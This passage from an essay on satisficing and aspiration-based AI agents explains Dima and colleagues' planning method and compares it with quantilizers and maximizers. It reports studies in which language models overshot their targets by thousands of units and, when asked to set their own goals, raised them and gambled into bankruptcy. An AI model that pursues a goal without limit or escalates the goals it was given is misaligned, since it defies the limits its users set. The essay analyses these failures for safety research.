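5. It takes one of the actions, sees which state it has reached, and sets a new aspiration for that state.

The last step adjusts the agent's aspiration after a chance outcome so that the agent still meets its original aspiration on average. Suppose it aspires to 10 units and takes an action that leads with equal probability to a poor site or a rich one. It can expect between 0 and 8 units at the poor site and between 4 and 28 at the rich one, depending on what it does there. The average range is 2 to 18, and its aspiration of 10 is halfway up. It therefore aims halfway up the range at whichever site it reaches, which means 4 units at the poor site or 16 at the rich one, for an average of 10.

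Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets a feasible aspiration on average if there are finitely many states, it never returns to a state, and it knows the probabilities. Such problems have an optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ever-better cases. But the proof relies on the reference policies, and these needn't include the best one. In the wait-or-cash-in problem, plans to cash in at step 5 and at step 20 would do for an aspiration of 10. (So, of course, would cashing in at step 10.)

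The agent needs fairly little computation. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but they ran numerical experiments in random environments with two actions per state. The average number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. A simplified calculation gives an average of 2*d* + 1 attempts for *d* quantities, or 11 for five. The experiments didn't test whether the agent behaved safely. Dima and colleagues also report preliminary signs that an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error when there is only one quantity.

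### What an average leaves out

An agent that aims for an average of 10 by mixing options worth 5 and 20 never gets 10. Two times out of three it gets 5, which is a failure if the user needs 10. It could also reach the same average by taking a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of producing a billion units and otherwise producing nothing, the same long shot that caused trouble for Armstrong's satisficer.

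Dima and colleagues offer several remedies. The agent can favor actions that keep the total from varying much. The user can also state an aspiration as a probability, such as at least a 90 percent chance of getting 10 or more. But a probability target may conflict with a target for the average. If the only options are worth 5 and 20, a 90 percent chance of at least 10 requires the agent to take 20 at least nine times out of ten. Its average is then at least 18.5, so it can't also average 10.

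Many combinations of actions meet the same aspiration, so the agent can take safety into account when choosing among them. It could prefer actions that resemble what people usually do, or avoid states from which it could throw its environment into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any such safety measure, since that could bring back the problems they want to avoid. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more probable. They compare this to quantilizers, reasoning that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

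Aiming at an exact value also weakens Armstrong's argument. If the agent's aspiration is 10, turning itself into a maximizer that would produce a million paperclips would not meet it. The agent would still have to avoid mixing a small chance of becoming a maximizer with a large chance of doing nothing. If the user asks only for "at least 10", the agent starts as an ordinary satisficer. But the aspirations it passes on may have upper limits, so it will avoid maximizing in some later situations where an ordinary satisficer might not.

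### Do trained models stop when they have enough?

Designers write a target into these agents explicitly. Large language models instead learn from huge amounts of text and further training, and people usually give them targets in words. It is hard to tell from a model's program whether it will follow such a target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) suggests checking whether the agent behaves differently once it reaches the acceptable range, as a satisficer would but a maximizer would not.

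*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, a model had to keep a quantity close to a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step the model chose how much to add and received a reward that fell if the quantity was too high or too low. Both models largely succeeded. In another task, they had to control two independent quantities, and both models often kept adding to one long after it had passed its target.

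The most extreme example came from GPT-4o mini. By step 31 it was 309 units above one of its targets. It had just added 15 units. It then added 20, 25, and so on, with a few interruptions, up to 325 at step 99. It finished almost 11,000 units above the target. In another run it kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to one of them and finished 227 units above its target.

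Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may revert to maximizing without limit when they are confused. But a model that maximized its reward would have stopped, because going further above the target reduced the reward. They also hypothesize that models increasingly copy their own recent actions. This seems to fit the most extreme run better, since the model kept adding 5 to the previous amount, which looks like continuing a number pattern. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

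In a third task, the models had to divide 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. There was no target, but a sensible agent would have kept the goals roughly balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started giving everything to the first goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the goals helped a lot, though GPT-4o mini still ended one such run with 125 and 1,105.

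The study ran each task only ten times per model and reports selected failures instead of overall failure rates. Some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a longer account, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averaging the runs would hide the failures because they began at different steps and affected different quantities. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have counted the runs that failed.

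### When a model sets its own target

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied targets that models chose for themselves. They gave six models, including the two from *BioBlue*, a series of choices between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles, each of which lost money on average. They asked the model to set its own goal in some games, told it to maximize its reward in others, and did both or neither in the rest. They ran 2,400 games for each kind of instruction.

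| Result | Without an instruction to set a goal | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the model went bankrupt | 18.6–18.8% | 35.7–35.8% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 47.8–49.8% |
| The same, counting only goals it stated outright | about 0% | 25–37% |

Some of the difference in the last two rows is expected, since a model is more likely to raise a goal if someone has asked it to have one. But raising it in a quarter or more of the games is a poor sign for a design that relies on the model's own judgment of what is enough. The models raised their aspirations as Schmidtz's house hunter did, but they didn't have his reason to expect something better.

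Telling a model to maximize its reward did not make bankruptcy more common than in games without such an instruction. Leaving immediately maximized the expected balance, so the instruction gave the model no reason to gamble, which may explain the result. A model could reach a target above its starting balance only by gambling. The results therefore show how a target can encourage risk when the safe option falls short of it, but not that aspirations are generally riskier than maximizing.

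Lee and colleagues also varied how often a model could change its stake in a slot machine game. One small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85 percent when it could choose again every round. Binding the model helped here, although it was bound to a stake and not a goal. The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones might behave differently.

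### Who sets the level, and what if it is out of reach?

Unlike the historian with her book, a paperclip agent has no project of its own, so a person has to set its aspiration level. In Dima and colleagues' design, the aspiration works like an instruction from the user. They also suggest that a larger system could set aspirations for the parts of a task while maximizing something overall. The paperclip agent would then aim at enough only because a maximizer had calculated that this number was enough. This is close to Schmidtz's view that satisficing in one part of life serves the good of the whole.

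A finite target can also be too high. Someone who asks for a trillion paperclips has set a limit, but an agent that tries to reach it may need a huge amount of steel. A quantilizer is less likely to cause this kind of trouble because it has no target to reach and chooses among actions people might take, and few people would try to collect that much steel.

The designs fail in different ways when no option meets the target, for example when the target is 10 and no option is worth more than 8.

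| Design | What the designer sets | What happens if the target is 10 and nothing exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the chance of reaching the target | Target | Every action ties at zero |
| Accept any expected value at or above the target | Target | No action is acceptable |
| Quantilizer | *q* and the base distribution | Picks from the top fraction as usual |
| Aspiration-based planner | Acceptable expected totals | No mixture of actions meets the aspiration |

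The first design gets worse if there is a small chance of success. It prefers a 1 percent chance of 10, with nothing otherwise, to a certain 9, because it scores a near miss the same as nothing. The second design needs a fallback. It could maximize until the target comes within reach, as one of Armstrong's commenters suggested. But if the options are worth 8 − 1/*n*, there is no best one, and the fallback fails for the same reason as the maximizing clause in the absolute rule. The quantilizer always has something to pick, but it doesn't indicate when the result falls short of enough.

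Aspiration-based planning has an advantage here because the planner can check whether an aspiration is feasible before the agent acts, and the user can lower it if it isn't. With options worth 8 − 1/*n*, an aspiration of exactly 8 isn't feasible, since every mixture of these options averages less than 8. Aspirations of 7.9 and 7.99 are feasible. The user again has to decide how close is close enough, but she can do so before the agent starts, and the agent can then meet the aspiration without looking for a best option.
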